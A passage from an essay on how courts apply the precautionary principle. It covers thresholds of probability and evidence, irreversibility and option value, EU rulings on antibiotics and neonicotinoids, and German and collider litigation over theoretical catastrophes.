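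The opinion also deals with harm that no single actor causes. The ICJ considered the accumulation of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and held that the duty applies even though many different kinds of conduct contribute to climate change. A court that looked only at one power station would never find significant harm, because one station makes almost no difference to the climate. In *Telstra*, Preston similarly counted the "incremental or cumulative impacts of multiple or repeated actions" among the threats a decision-maker should consider.

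Cumulative harm is harder to use against a single project. Estcourt cites a 2011 New South Wales case in which Justice Pain cautioned that planning law operates locally, one application at a time, and is not aimed at global problems such as climate change. He infers that such problems are relevant to a planning decision but do not necessarily decide it. A court can therefore accept that the total damage is grave and still approve a project that adds to it. The ICJ could avoid this difficulty because the General Assembly had asked about the obligations of states in general, not about a particular permit.

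Climate change is also an easier case than most for a rule about risk. The court treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science and found that accumulated emissions are already causing significant harm. Its reasoning about harm with many contributors would apply in other fields, but it is less useful for a threat whose existence scientists still dispute.

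### Very large harms with very low probabilities

Courts disagree about how likely damage must be to count as a "threat". According to Preston, a South Australian court held in a 1999 case involving a tuna boat owners' association that a threat means a "likelihood" or "probability". Osborn required much less in the Brown Mountain case. He used a test from a 1980 High Court judgment, under which even a remote risk is real if it is not "far-fetched or fanciful".

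Compare two threats, one with a 1 in 2 chance of killing 20 people and the other with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases. If a threat means a likelihood, the first qualifies and the second does not, and the size of the second never comes into it. (The South Australian court has elsewhere referred to "a likelihood or possibility", so its bar may be lower than this in practice.)

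Both threats could pass Osborn's test, provided that the second rests on a scientifically plausible scenario. A fanciful scenario would fail however much damage it involved. The 10 million deaths do not make up for the low probability. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 20 people would be just as real a risk. The court considers the number of deaths afterwards, when it decides whether the damage would be serious and how much precaution is appropriate.

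Osborn may not have meant the threshold to be quite so low. Elsewhere in the judgment he wrote that the principle may apply where it is "probable or seriously possible" that logging significantly threatens an endangered species. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance is hard to describe as seriously possible. He did not have to choose between the two phrases to rule on the frogs and the quoll, and a later court faced with a remote catastrophe could cite either.

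The climate opinion leaves the most room for a trade-off between probability and severity. Its headnotes list the "probability or foreseeability" of harm and its "severity or magnitude" as the elements of risk, so a state could not dismiss the second threat merely because it is improbable. The headnotes give no formula for combining these elements. If a court multiplied probability by severity, the two threats would count equally, but some extremely small risks would still be negligible. Even if R&D Orange No. 17, the imaginary food additive with a one in 10<sup>19</sup> risk, could kill all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be less than a billionth of one.

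Preston describes another trade-off, between the size of the harm and the strength of the evidence. A decision-maker may act on a highly uncertain threat if the clause covers only serious or irreversible damage, but the threat should be close to certain if the clause covers any "potential adverse effects", as the Cartagena Protocol does. Uncertainty here is different from low probability. Engineers might know from long experience that a type of dam fails once in a million years, which is a low probability with very little uncertainty. Preston would deal with that dam through prevention rather than precaution, because someone can calculate the risk and insure against it.

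The same goes for the two threats above, whose probabilities are known exactly. In a real precautionary case, a judge would probably have a scenario that only some experts find credible, rather than a figure like 1 in 1,000,000. Under Preston's approach, the prospect of 10 million deaths would then justify acting on weaker evidence than the prospect of 20 deaths, though still not on speculation.

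## What makes damage irreversible

Under the Rio wording, irreversible damage can meet the trigger without being serious, so the trigger's scope depends on what "irreversible" means. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Taken literally, then, the word excludes no losses. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get those working hours back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the lost use of the oil during those years can't be recovered.

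Whether damage counts as irreversible also depends on how the loss is described. A government can demolish a highway that it built on open land in May, which makes the loss of the land look reversible, but nobody can go back and use the land for something else that May. A court that accepted such narrow descriptions would find that every building permit causes irreversible damage. Sunstein thinks that when environmentalists call damage irreversible, they mean a large-scale change in environmental conditions that is permanent or nearly so.

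### How hard the damage is to undo

A court could treat damage as irreversible only if it is physically impossible to undo, as with death or extinction. That rule would be clear, but it would include trivial losses such as a wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example of an irreversible loss that calls for no special precautions. It might also exclude a serious harm like climate change, because no law of physics prevents people from removing greenhouse gases, even those that stay in the air for centuries. Technology also changes what is physically possible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, even allows that people may one day recreate extinct species.

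A looser rule counts damage as irreversible when undoing it would take too long or cost too much. Preston took this approach in *Telstra*, listing the time, difficulty and expense of reversal among his factors. Reversibility then becomes a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much time or expense is too much. Ten years may be a short time for a coast to recover from an oil spill, but it is long enough to put the local fishing fleet out of business.

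Whether damage is reversible also depends on what people decide to count as recovery. The OECD notes that if farmers clear an ancient forest and later abandon the land, a new forest may grow that looks much like the old one but has a different ecology. The damage is reversible if recovery means having trees there again, but perhaps not if it means restoring the original ecosystem.

### Losses without a substitute

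Some losses seem irreversible regardless of how hard they are to repair. Suppose engineers divert a wild river and later build an artificial watercourse along the old route. It may carry the same water and support the same fish, but people who valued the river for its origins and history would not regard it as the same river. Sunstein draws on environmental ethics to argue that such losses are irreversible because what people lose is unique, and neither money nor a replica can replace it.

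Sunstein does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable. People pay limited sums to protect endangered species, and they take some precautions for their children but not others. The economist Jonathan Aldred goes further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, and he uses this to defend maximin in those cases. Sunstein's view fits better with how people behave, but it helps regulators less. It explains why losing a species is more than a financial loss but not how much anyone should spend to save it, and Sunstein admits that it is hard to put into practice.

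Irreversibility can make damage more serious. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because death is permanent. The philosopher David Resnik judges a threat's seriousness partly by whether the damage seems reversible. But if irreversibility mattered only because it made damage more serious, the words "or irreversible" would add nothing to the Rio trigger. Economists have found a separate reason to care about it, which applies even when the permanent harm is no larger than a temporary one.

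### Option value

A financial option is a right, but not a duty, to do something later, such as buy a share at a fixed price in six months. People pay for options because they expect to know more by then. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) applies this idea to regulation. It argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Sunstein calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and distinguishes it from a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which concerns worst-case outcomes.

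The economic analysis of irreversible damage goes back to two papers from 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging before anyone knows what the forest is worth. Because the authorities could still log a preserved forest later but could not undo logging, they should subtract something from the expected benefits of logging to reflect the choice they would lose. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average outcome.

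Suppose that deploying a new technology now yields a benefit of 10 this period and, if the technology is safe, 100 next period. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 300 next period unless the developer can withdraw it. The first period of use reveals whether it is harmful.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 300) | 70 |
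| Wait one period, learn whether it is safe, and deploy only if it is | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, and deploy anyway | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 300) | 60 |
| Deploy now, with free withdrawal | 10 + (0.9 × 100) | 100 |

If nobody can withdraw the technology, waiting to learn gives up a benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 30, so it is better than deploying now by 20. The OECD would call that 20 the quasi-option value, which is the gain from waiting over the best choice available to someone who must commit now. If nobody learns anything during the delay, waiting gives up the benefit of 10 and the risk remains. If the developer can withdraw the technology without loss, it can deploy now, gain the 10, find out whether the technology is harmful and withdraw it before it does any damage. Waiting is therefore better only if the damage is irreversible and people learn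 about the risk during the delay.

Both conditions come in degrees. If withdrawing a harmful technology cost 50, deploying now would be worth 95, which is still better than waiting. The two choices are equal when withdrawal costs 100, and waiting is better above that. That threshold would rise to 200 if deployment yielded 20 in the first period instead of 10. A court therefore can't tell from the repair bill alone whether damage is "too costly" to undo, because the answer also depends on how likely the harm is and what people give up by waiting.

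Research during the delay need not be conclusive either for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose a test never flags a safe technology as harmful but detects a harmful one only half the time. Waiting for the result is worth 75, compared with 70 for deploying now. Waiting is not worthwhile if the test detects fewer than one in three harmful technologies.

Sometimes a technology's harm can be discovered only by using it, so the developer learns nothing by waiting. A small trial may then be the best choice. If the developer deploys the technology at a tenth of the full scale, the benefit this period falls to 1 and the possible loss to 30, and the plan as a whole is worth 88. Preston saw adaptive management as one way to keep a margin for error. A small trial works only if the damage it can do is also small. But a pest can spread across a continent from one field, and people can copy an AI model's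 weights without limit once they are public.

According to Bateman and Cashmere, Preston's factors for assessing scientific uncertainty in his test also included whether anyone could reduce that uncertainty, given what is possible in principle, affordable and achievable within a reasonable time. The regulator with the tin coating would learn something by waiting for a decisive study, but the public would go without any benefits the coating has for about twenty years.

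### How general the result is

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise in a straight line. Most regulators also decide how much of an activity to allow, and economists have argued about whether the result holds for those decisions. In a 1980 paper, Larry Epstein considered a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Depending on how easily workers can replace machines, the prospect of learning the price may lead the firm to buy more machinery now, which looks like the opposite of caution.

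Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the effect holds much more widely than this suggests. They judge how cautious a choice is by how close it comes to the one that leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest investment. They accept two exceptions but consider them probably rare in practice. Even if they are right, a regulator cannot assume that expecting better information later is always a reason to do less today.

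There is also little evidence about how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty made much less difference than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to people in other countries.

### Irreversibility in court

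American courts have the most developed practice on irreversibility, although it concerns interim orders and planning duties rather than a trigger like Rio's. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in an environmental impact statement. The agency must do so before committing the resources, while the information can still affect the decision.

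The closest counterpart to irreversible damage is "irreparable harm". To get a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the court has decided the case, a claimant usually has to show that such harm is likely. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what can be done is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. This definition combines the difficulty of repair with the lack of a substitute.

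Some federal appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, so an agency that had failed to assess a project properly could expect an injunction. The Supreme Court objected to automatic injunctions in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), a case about Navy weapons training without a permit to discharge ordnance into the sea. In *Amoco v. Village of Gambell* (1987), it rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. But it added that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages" and is often permanent or long-lasting. Sunstein reasonably finds this too simple, since some polluted rivers recover. Under the Court's reasoning, though, a claimant who shows that environmental injury is likely will usually get the injunction.

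In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, described a kind of irreversibility that comes from officials' reluctance to tear down a project once construction is under way. If they approve the project before studying its effects, a later study may change nothing, even if it finds serious damage. The commitment is then irreversible in practice, although the construction could be physically undone. Breyer did not want an injunction in every such case, but he wanted judges to take this risk into account.

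Two recent articles defend interim orders on similar grounds. Brooks (2023) argues that a preliminary hearing is distinctive because the court will reconsider its decision later, not because the court is uncertain. Brooks concludes that judges should weigh the option value of each interim choice along with the merits. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that these orders serve to preview the final decision, speed it up, and protect the court's final choice of remedies. If loggers fell a forest before the trial, a later ruling to protect it is of little use. The economic argument from option value also fits interim orders unusually well because they end at a known point, by which time the court will have heard more evidence. A permanent ban has no built-in end point, so the case for it has to rest on something other than option value.

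### Irreversible losses from delay

Precaution can cause permanent losses of its own. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that the concept matters in public health and medicine as well as the environment. The losses from delay are easiest to see in medicine. Suppose the numbers in the example are lives, and a drug would save 10 people this year. Next year it would save 100 if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it would kill 300 instead. If the regulator waits a year, the 10 people whom the drug would have saved this year die.

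The regulator should still wait on these numbers, because the delay avoids an expected 30 deaths. If the drug would save 40 people this year, the regulator should approve it now. The regulator has to weigh deaths from delay against the benefit of waiting, and will wait too often if it counts only the permanent harm that the drug might do.

Delaying a life-saving drug and approving a harmful product that nobody can recall both cause irreversible losses, but only the approval is an irreversible decision. The regulator can end the delay next year, and from then on the drug saves people. After the approval, the harm continues whatever anyone later decides. Arrow and Fisher's argument is about irreversible decisions, so it applies only to the approval.

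That difference disappears if the delay itself lets some harm get out of control. American courts recognised such cases even when they presumed that environmental damage was irreparable. For example, a judge would refuse to close a logging road if the closure kept foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the national forests. Delay can also destroy the technology it was meant to hold back, if the company runs out of money and its research team breaks up.

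Protective measures may be irreversible too. A power company that replaces its coal plants cannot get its money back if the danger turns out to be small, so option value can also be a reason to postpone environmental protection. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup.

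In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Judge Richard Posner argues that modest emissions cuts now buy an option to slow warming later at a lower cost. Other writers conclude from the same uncertainty and irreversibility that governments should invest less for now, because they can't recover the money. Fisher himself wrote in 2001 that the theory alone does not show which side is right. Sunstein favors faster action because he judges the losses from warming to be larger, not because of irreversibility alone.

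Keeping an option open may burden people other than those it protects. Sunstein gives the example of genetic engineering, where some of the risks are irreversible but poor countries are likely to benefit the most. A rich country loses little by delaying a new crop until more research is done, but a poor country may lose several harvests from the same delay.

A threat can still meet the trigger despite all this. Under Preston's approach, a court considers the losses from delay afterwards, when it chooses a measure. He accepted that precaution may then have to give way to people's rights to food, water, health and shelter.

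## How much evidence a threat needs

The knowledge condition for precaution requires more than conjecture and less than near certainty. The upper limit rarely decides a case, but it may affect which measures a regulator can adopt. The EU's General Food Law allows only provisional measures on precautionary grounds, so a regulator who wanted to ban the tin coating permanently would have a reason to keep looking for proof.

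The leading EU case on the floor concerns an antibiotic that farmers fed to livestock to make the animals grow faster.

### The antibiotic in the feed

The antibiotic, virginiamycin, belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that doctors also use against human infections. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the whole class and pass the resistance on to people, so that the medicines would stop working. In 1998 nobody had proved that this happened, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education. But the World Health Organization and other expert bodies had already recommended that farmers stop the practice, either at once or gradually.

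Denmark banned virginiamycin first, under a clause that lets a member state suspend an approved additive on its own territory when new information points to a danger. Its main evidence was a Danish Veterinary Laboratory report, which Olivier Segnana describes in *The Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance* (2002). The laboratory admitted that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish doctors were not yet treating patients with streptogramins. But doctors might need the drugs later, and using virginiamycin on farms would make resistance more likely by then.

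The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for advice. In July 1998 SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. SCAN thought a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passes from livestock. A week later Denmark produced a study on live rats, with further evidence that resistance could be transferred. SCAN replied that the study added nothing new.

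The EU also faced a deadline. Sweden had restricted antibiotics in feed before it joined the EU and could keep its own rules only until the end of 1998, by which time the EU had to decide whether to change the common rules. That December, the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

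### Why the ban survived

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. It held that, as in the case about British beef, the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious.

The court then set a minimum standard of evidence. The Council could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that rested on "mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk, but did not have to demonstrate it. One reason for requiring this support was that scientists can never prove that an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk, so the Council could ban any additive if a hypothesis were enough.

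The court then divided the work between scientists, who estimate how probable and how serious the harm is, and politicians, who decide how much risk society should accept. The scientists' advice must be excellent, independent and transparent. The rule against hypothetical risk applies to the scientific assessment, while the Council has a great deal of freedom in making the political decision.

Pfizer objected that the Council had overruled its own scientists. The court answered that SCAN only gave advice, and that its members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. The Council could depart from SCAN's opinion if it gave specific reasons of at least the same scientific level. The court also found that the Council, though it rejected SCAN's conclusion, had relied mainly on material that SCAN itself had analysed.

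Their disagreement was also narrower than it looks. SCAN's conclusion concerned an immediate risk in Denmark, while the Council had to consider the whole EU over the long term, and the court described resistance as a "virtually irreversible phenomenon". SCAN and the Council could therefore both have been right, since one was judging the risk to Danish patients in 1998 and the other the risk to European patients twenty years later.

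The rat study was harder for the Council to rely on. SCAN had dismissed it without giving reasons or following its own procedure, so the court refused to count the dismissal as a scientific opinion. The Council pointed instead to another committee that had examined the study, but that committee consisted of government representatives and did not publish its analysis. The Council therefore had no independent expert advice on the newest evidence. The court held that a ban without such advice is lawful only in exceptional circumstances. It found that this case qualified because it considered the Council well enough informed by SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments.

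Pfizer also argued that resistance would do little harm because Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, new antibiotics could replace the old ones, and the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. The court disagreed, noting that doctors around the world had observed resistance, that medicine needs as many working antibiotics as it can keep, and that patients with weak immune systems most need protection. Three studies supported a possible link between the feed and resistance in people. They were not conclusive, but the Council did not have to wait for conclusive evidence. Given how serious the consequences could be, the court found no manifest error.

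On the same day, the Court of First Instance decided a companion case with less evidence, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). The Commission had not consulted SCAN about the antibiotic in that case, bacitracin zinc. The court accepted SCAN's opinions on other antibiotics in the ban and general reports on resistance from national and international bodies. An authority can therefore use evidence about one product to restrict another, at least if the danger arises in the same way.

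### Inconclusive studies

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, restated the test in *Case C-616/17* (2019), usually called *Blaise*. Activists in the south of France had damaged cans of Roundup, a weedkiller containing glyphosate, in several shops. According to Paulini's *Fact or Fiction*, they told the criminal court that they wanted to warn the shops and their customers, and they invoked the precautionary principle in their defence. The French judges asked whether the EU's pesticide regulation was cautious enough to be valid, and the Court of Justice found nothing to invalidate it.

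Under the formula in *Blaise*, authorities may restrict a product when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely "should the risk materialise". This requires harm to be likely if the risk materialises, but sets no minimum for the chance that it will. Read alone, the formula could therefore cover even R&D Orange No. 17, the imaginary food additive with a minuscule cancer risk. The *Pfizer* rule is still needed to exclude cases without real scientific support.

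The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the formula to pesticides and bees in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). The dispute went back to March 2012, when the journal *Science* published two studies of neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides. The researchers concluded that ordinary levels of two of these chemicals could considerably affect the survival of honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first recommended more research. In January 2013 it reported high acute risks to bees from several uses, including from dust from treated seeds and residues in nectar and pollen, along with many gaps in the data. Four months later the European Commission banned the main uses of three neonicotinoids on about 100 crops, and all use by amateurs.

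Bayer complained that EFSA had rushed its assessment. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court conceded that more time might have allowed EFSA to rule out some risks that did not exist. That matters because farmers may lose a useful product over a false alarm. But on appeal, the Court of Justice held that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment when precaution applies, because precaution is for cases where the science is incomplete. The Commission also did not have to wait for studies already under way.

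The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised a reasonable doubt about whether the chemicals still met the conditions for approval. Once the Commission had that evidence, Bayer had to show that the chemicals did meet them. The Commission needed no stronger evidence against an approved chemical than against a new one.

"Solid and convincing" evidence has to establish only a doubt, although the phrase sounds stricter than anything in *Pfizer*. EU law allows a pesticide to be approved only if an assessment shows that bees will hardly be exposed to it or that it has no unacceptable effects on their colonies. Solid evidence that the original studies missed a way bees come into contact with the chemical could therefore be enough, even if nobody had found a dead colony.

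EFSA had good evidence of danger to individual bees, while the legal test concerned colonies. Everyone accepted that the two were connected, but nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could act without knowing that number. By the same reasoning, the regulator assessing the tin coating would not have to know the exact dose at which it damages a child's liver.

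### Reasonable assumptions

The Commission went furthest beyond its evidence when it restricted leaf sprays. EFSA had assessed only treated seeds and granules, but the Commission assumed that spraying carried similar risks. The General Court allowed such restrictions only where the assumption was reasonable, and it examined two ways a sprayed chemical might spread through a plant.

One possibility was that the chemical might move down from the leaves. The studies on both sides were weak, and the General Court held that the Commission could not reasonably rely on this possibility. The other was that some of the spray would fall on the soil, where the roots could absorb it and carry it up through the plant. The General Court accepted this possibility, which was enough to uphold the restriction. On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the General Court had not allowed the Commission to act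 on a purely hypothetical risk.

The ban on amateur use depended on how people behave. Neither side had shown how often gardeners misuse pesticides. Bayer claimed that a survey showed some 80% of people read the label always or most of the time. The General Court found that the survey's figure was 66%, and that the other 34% read the label only sometimes or never. It accepted that amateurs were more likely than professionals to ignore the instructions. The court upheld the ban even for indoor use, which would hardly endanger bees if everyone followed the label, because some people might be tempted to use the product outdoors.

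The Court of Justice took into account how toxic these chemicals are to bees. Strong evidence about the hazard therefore partly made up for weak evidence about misuse. This seems reasonable, though a survey about reading labels doesn't directly show that people spray indoor products on their gardens. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, aptly describe the General Court's judgment as taking a "precautionary approach to evidence".

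### Plausible indications and minority opinions

International law requires less evidence than EU law in at least one field. Under the seabed chamber's test, "plausible indications of potential risks" are enough, and these can amount to much less than the data the Council needed to ban virginiamycin.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber was describing when a state has to take care, which may only require paying for a survey. Pfizer, by contrast, faced a ban and lost its European market for virginiamycin as a feed additive. It makes sense to require less evidence for a survey than for a ban, so a lawyer who cites the chamber's test in support of a ban is stretching it.

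Preston's standard in *Telstra* was roughly scientific plausibility, and the experts in that case were unanimous. If they had been divided, he would have had to consider how many of them must take a threat seriously before a government may act.

In *Hormones*, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may act in good faith on a divergent scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The regulator with the tin coating could therefore rely on the two small studies even if most toxicologists trusted the larger one.

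This rule concerns the scientist's standing more than the evidence, which is a weakness because respected scientists sometimes speculate. Suppose an eminent toxicologist says that the coating worries her but has no data to point to. She is a qualified and respected source, but under *Pfizer* a ban based on her word alone would be based on conjecture. The EU rule puts more weight on the evidence. The Council could go against its official advisers without finding a rival panel that agreed with it, as long as it had data and could explain, at the same scientific level as the advisers, why it read the data differently.

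### The standards in order

The table lists the standards from least to most strict, with the evidence a regulator would probably need under each to act against the tin coating.

| Standard | Source | Evidence about the coating |
|---|---|---|
| A risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" | Osborn in the Brown Mountain case (2010) | A believable account of how the coating could get into food and injure children |
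| "plausible indications of potential risks" | Seabed chamber (2011) | One of the rat studies |
| Scientific plausibility | Preston in *Telstra* (2006) | A rat study, and a biological reason to expect the same effect in people |
| A divergent opinion from a qualified and respected source | WTO Appellate Body in *Hormones* (1998) | Toxicologists of good standing who think the coating dangerous, even if most disagree |
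| Adequate support in the available scientific data | *Pfizer* (2002) | An expert assessment of all three studies, with reasons for taking the first two seriously |
| "solid and convincing evidence" that raises a reasonable doubt about safety | *Bayer* (2021) | The same assessment, if it casts real doubt on the company's case for approval |
| A "likelihood" or "probability" of harm | South Australian tuna case (1999) | Evidence that the coating will probably injure children |

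The order is only approximate, because judges chose these words for different purposes. The *Hormones* standard is the hardest to place. It would be very lenient if any respected dissenter were enough, but fairly strict if the dissenter needed good data. *Bayer* comes after *Pfizer* because of its wording, but the two could easily produce the same result. A regulator may find it easier to raise a solid doubt about safety than to gather adequate support for a finding of risk.

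The two rat studies would probably meet every standard except the last. If nobody had tested the coating, and the only reason for concern was its chemical resemblance to a known liver toxin, the evidence would meet the lowest standard and perhaps the next two. Under EU law the outcome would depend on how close the resemblance was. The General Court let the Commission extend its findings from treated seeds to leaf sprays, but both uses involved the same chemical, and the Commission could describe how it would reach the bees.

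### How closely judges check

The wording of the floor matters less if judges do not enforce it. A Bayer spokesperson complained that the 2021 judgment seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence (Insurance Journal, *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides*, 2021). The complaint is fair, even understated, about opening a review. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may start one at any time, and that the General Court had erred in requiring new scientific knowledge. But the Commission still needs solid and convincing evidence before it can restrict anything.

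A broader complaint is that judges are too quick to accept the evidence for the restriction itself. In these cases EU judges check for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion, and they do not choose between competing scientific views. Segnana defends this approach on the ground that politicians rather than scientists should decide which risks are acceptable to society. That argument justifies deference on the political decision better than it justifies deference on the facts, where the court in *Pfizer* also gave the institutions some discretion. If judges defer to the Council on whether the data adequately support a risk, the Council is in effect judging whether it has met the minimum standard of evidence.

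The cases give critics a good deal of support. In two judgments on the same day in 2002, against Pfizer and Alpharma, the court laid down a demanding rule about expert advice and then excused the institutions from it. In the neonicotinoid case, which Bayer lost, the court accepted the route through the soil largely because the Commission had described it.

But none of the challengers faced a ban based on conjecture. The Council had three studies on virginiamycin, and EFSA had found high acute risks to bees. A ban without scientific support might well fail, and these defeats don't rule that out. The dispute over leaf sprays came closest to testing the minimum evidence required, and there the General Court rejected one of the Commission's two assumptions. The court also corrected Bayer's survey figure, which shows that the judges read the evidence. The duty to give scientific reasons may have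 stopped some weak bans before anyone could challenge them, though the case law would contain little evidence of bans that were never adopted.

Judges are just as deferential when the complaint is that the authorities did too little. Agence Europe's *Court confirms validity of regulation on placing on market of plant* reports that in *Blaise* they found no manifest error by the EU legislature. In 2024 the General Court dismissed a case in which the campaign group PAN Europe invoked the precautionary principle against the renewed approval of the insecticide cypermethrin, according to Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024). The company would have a hard time in court challenging a ban on the tin coating based on the first two rat studies, as would the parents challenging an approval based on the third.

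## How courts treat threats known only from theory

Some feared catastrophes have never happened, so judges have only theories and calculations to go on. By contrast, the Council of the EU had studies of rats when it banned virginiamycin, and the European Commission had studies of bees when it restricted neonicotinoids. Courts have had to assess such threats under German nuclear law and in the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people thought might destroy the Earth.

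### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Such reactors are meant to make more nuclear fuel than they consume. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A regional court, alarmed by the dangers of plutonium, thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for these reactors and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

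In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court compared this wording with two weaker standards. Under the first, generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practising engineers think, but such rules lag behind new technology. The second, the state of the art, does not require general recognition. The Act's reference to scientific knowledge goes further, because officials must keep up with the science. Presumably, they must therefore consider accidents that physicists have calculated but no engineer has seen.

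The Act still allowed the authorities to license a reactor when they could not completely rule out future damage, as long as the probability was as low as possible. The worse the possible harm, the lower that probability had to be. The judges also declined to predict where breeder technology would lead. Kalkar was only a prototype, and parliament would not decide on large-scale use before the 1990s. If new dangers emerged in the meantime, parliament might have to reconsider.

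Decades later, in its order on the collider, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) cited *Kalkar* for the rule that science and technology must practically rule out a disaster of apocalyptic proportions. All citizens must bear whatever uncertainty lies beyond present knowledge. German lawyers call this remaining uncertainty *Restrisiko*, or residual risk. Rybski notes that the concept is controversial but that the court has applied it consistently.

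"Practically rule out" is a stricter test than "unlikely" but looser than "impossible", so somebody has to decide when a danger has been practically ruled out. In *Kalkar* the judges left that decision to the executive. The Federal Administrative Court's 1985 judgment on a permit for a nuclear plant at Wyhl became a standard reference on how far judges may review such decisions. Rülle-Hengesbach, a lawyer for people challenging the nuclear plant at Biblis, quotes a court's letter that cites the judgment on this point. The Constitutional Court also cited it in 2010, when it refused to settle a dispute among physicists.

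### What the collider's critics feared

The collider belongs to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel at almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Under some theories, the collisions could create microscopic black holes, regions where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape. The critics feared that one of these might survive and eventually swallow the planet.

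Even on the critics' assumptions, a black hole would take years to destroy the Earth, because atoms are almost entirely empty space and a black hole far smaller than an atom would rarely hit anything it could absorb. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, calculated that the world might end slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions.

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts how physicists changed their answer on whether a collider could make a black hole. A 1999 report on an earlier collider on Long Island dismissed the idea that any accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one. Its calculations assumed that space has three dimensions. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, the Large Hadron Collider might make a black hole every second.

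CERN's 2003 safety study accepted that black holes might appear, but argued that they would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN now needed a safety argument that didn't depend on evaporation.

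Steven Giddings, of the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN, provided one in 2008. They assumed the black holes were stable and calculated how fast they would grow, which depends on the number of dimensions in the universe. With seven dimensions, counting time, the Earth would last at least six billion years, by which time the Sun will probably have engulfed it. With five, it might last only 300,000 years, which was too short to be reassuring.

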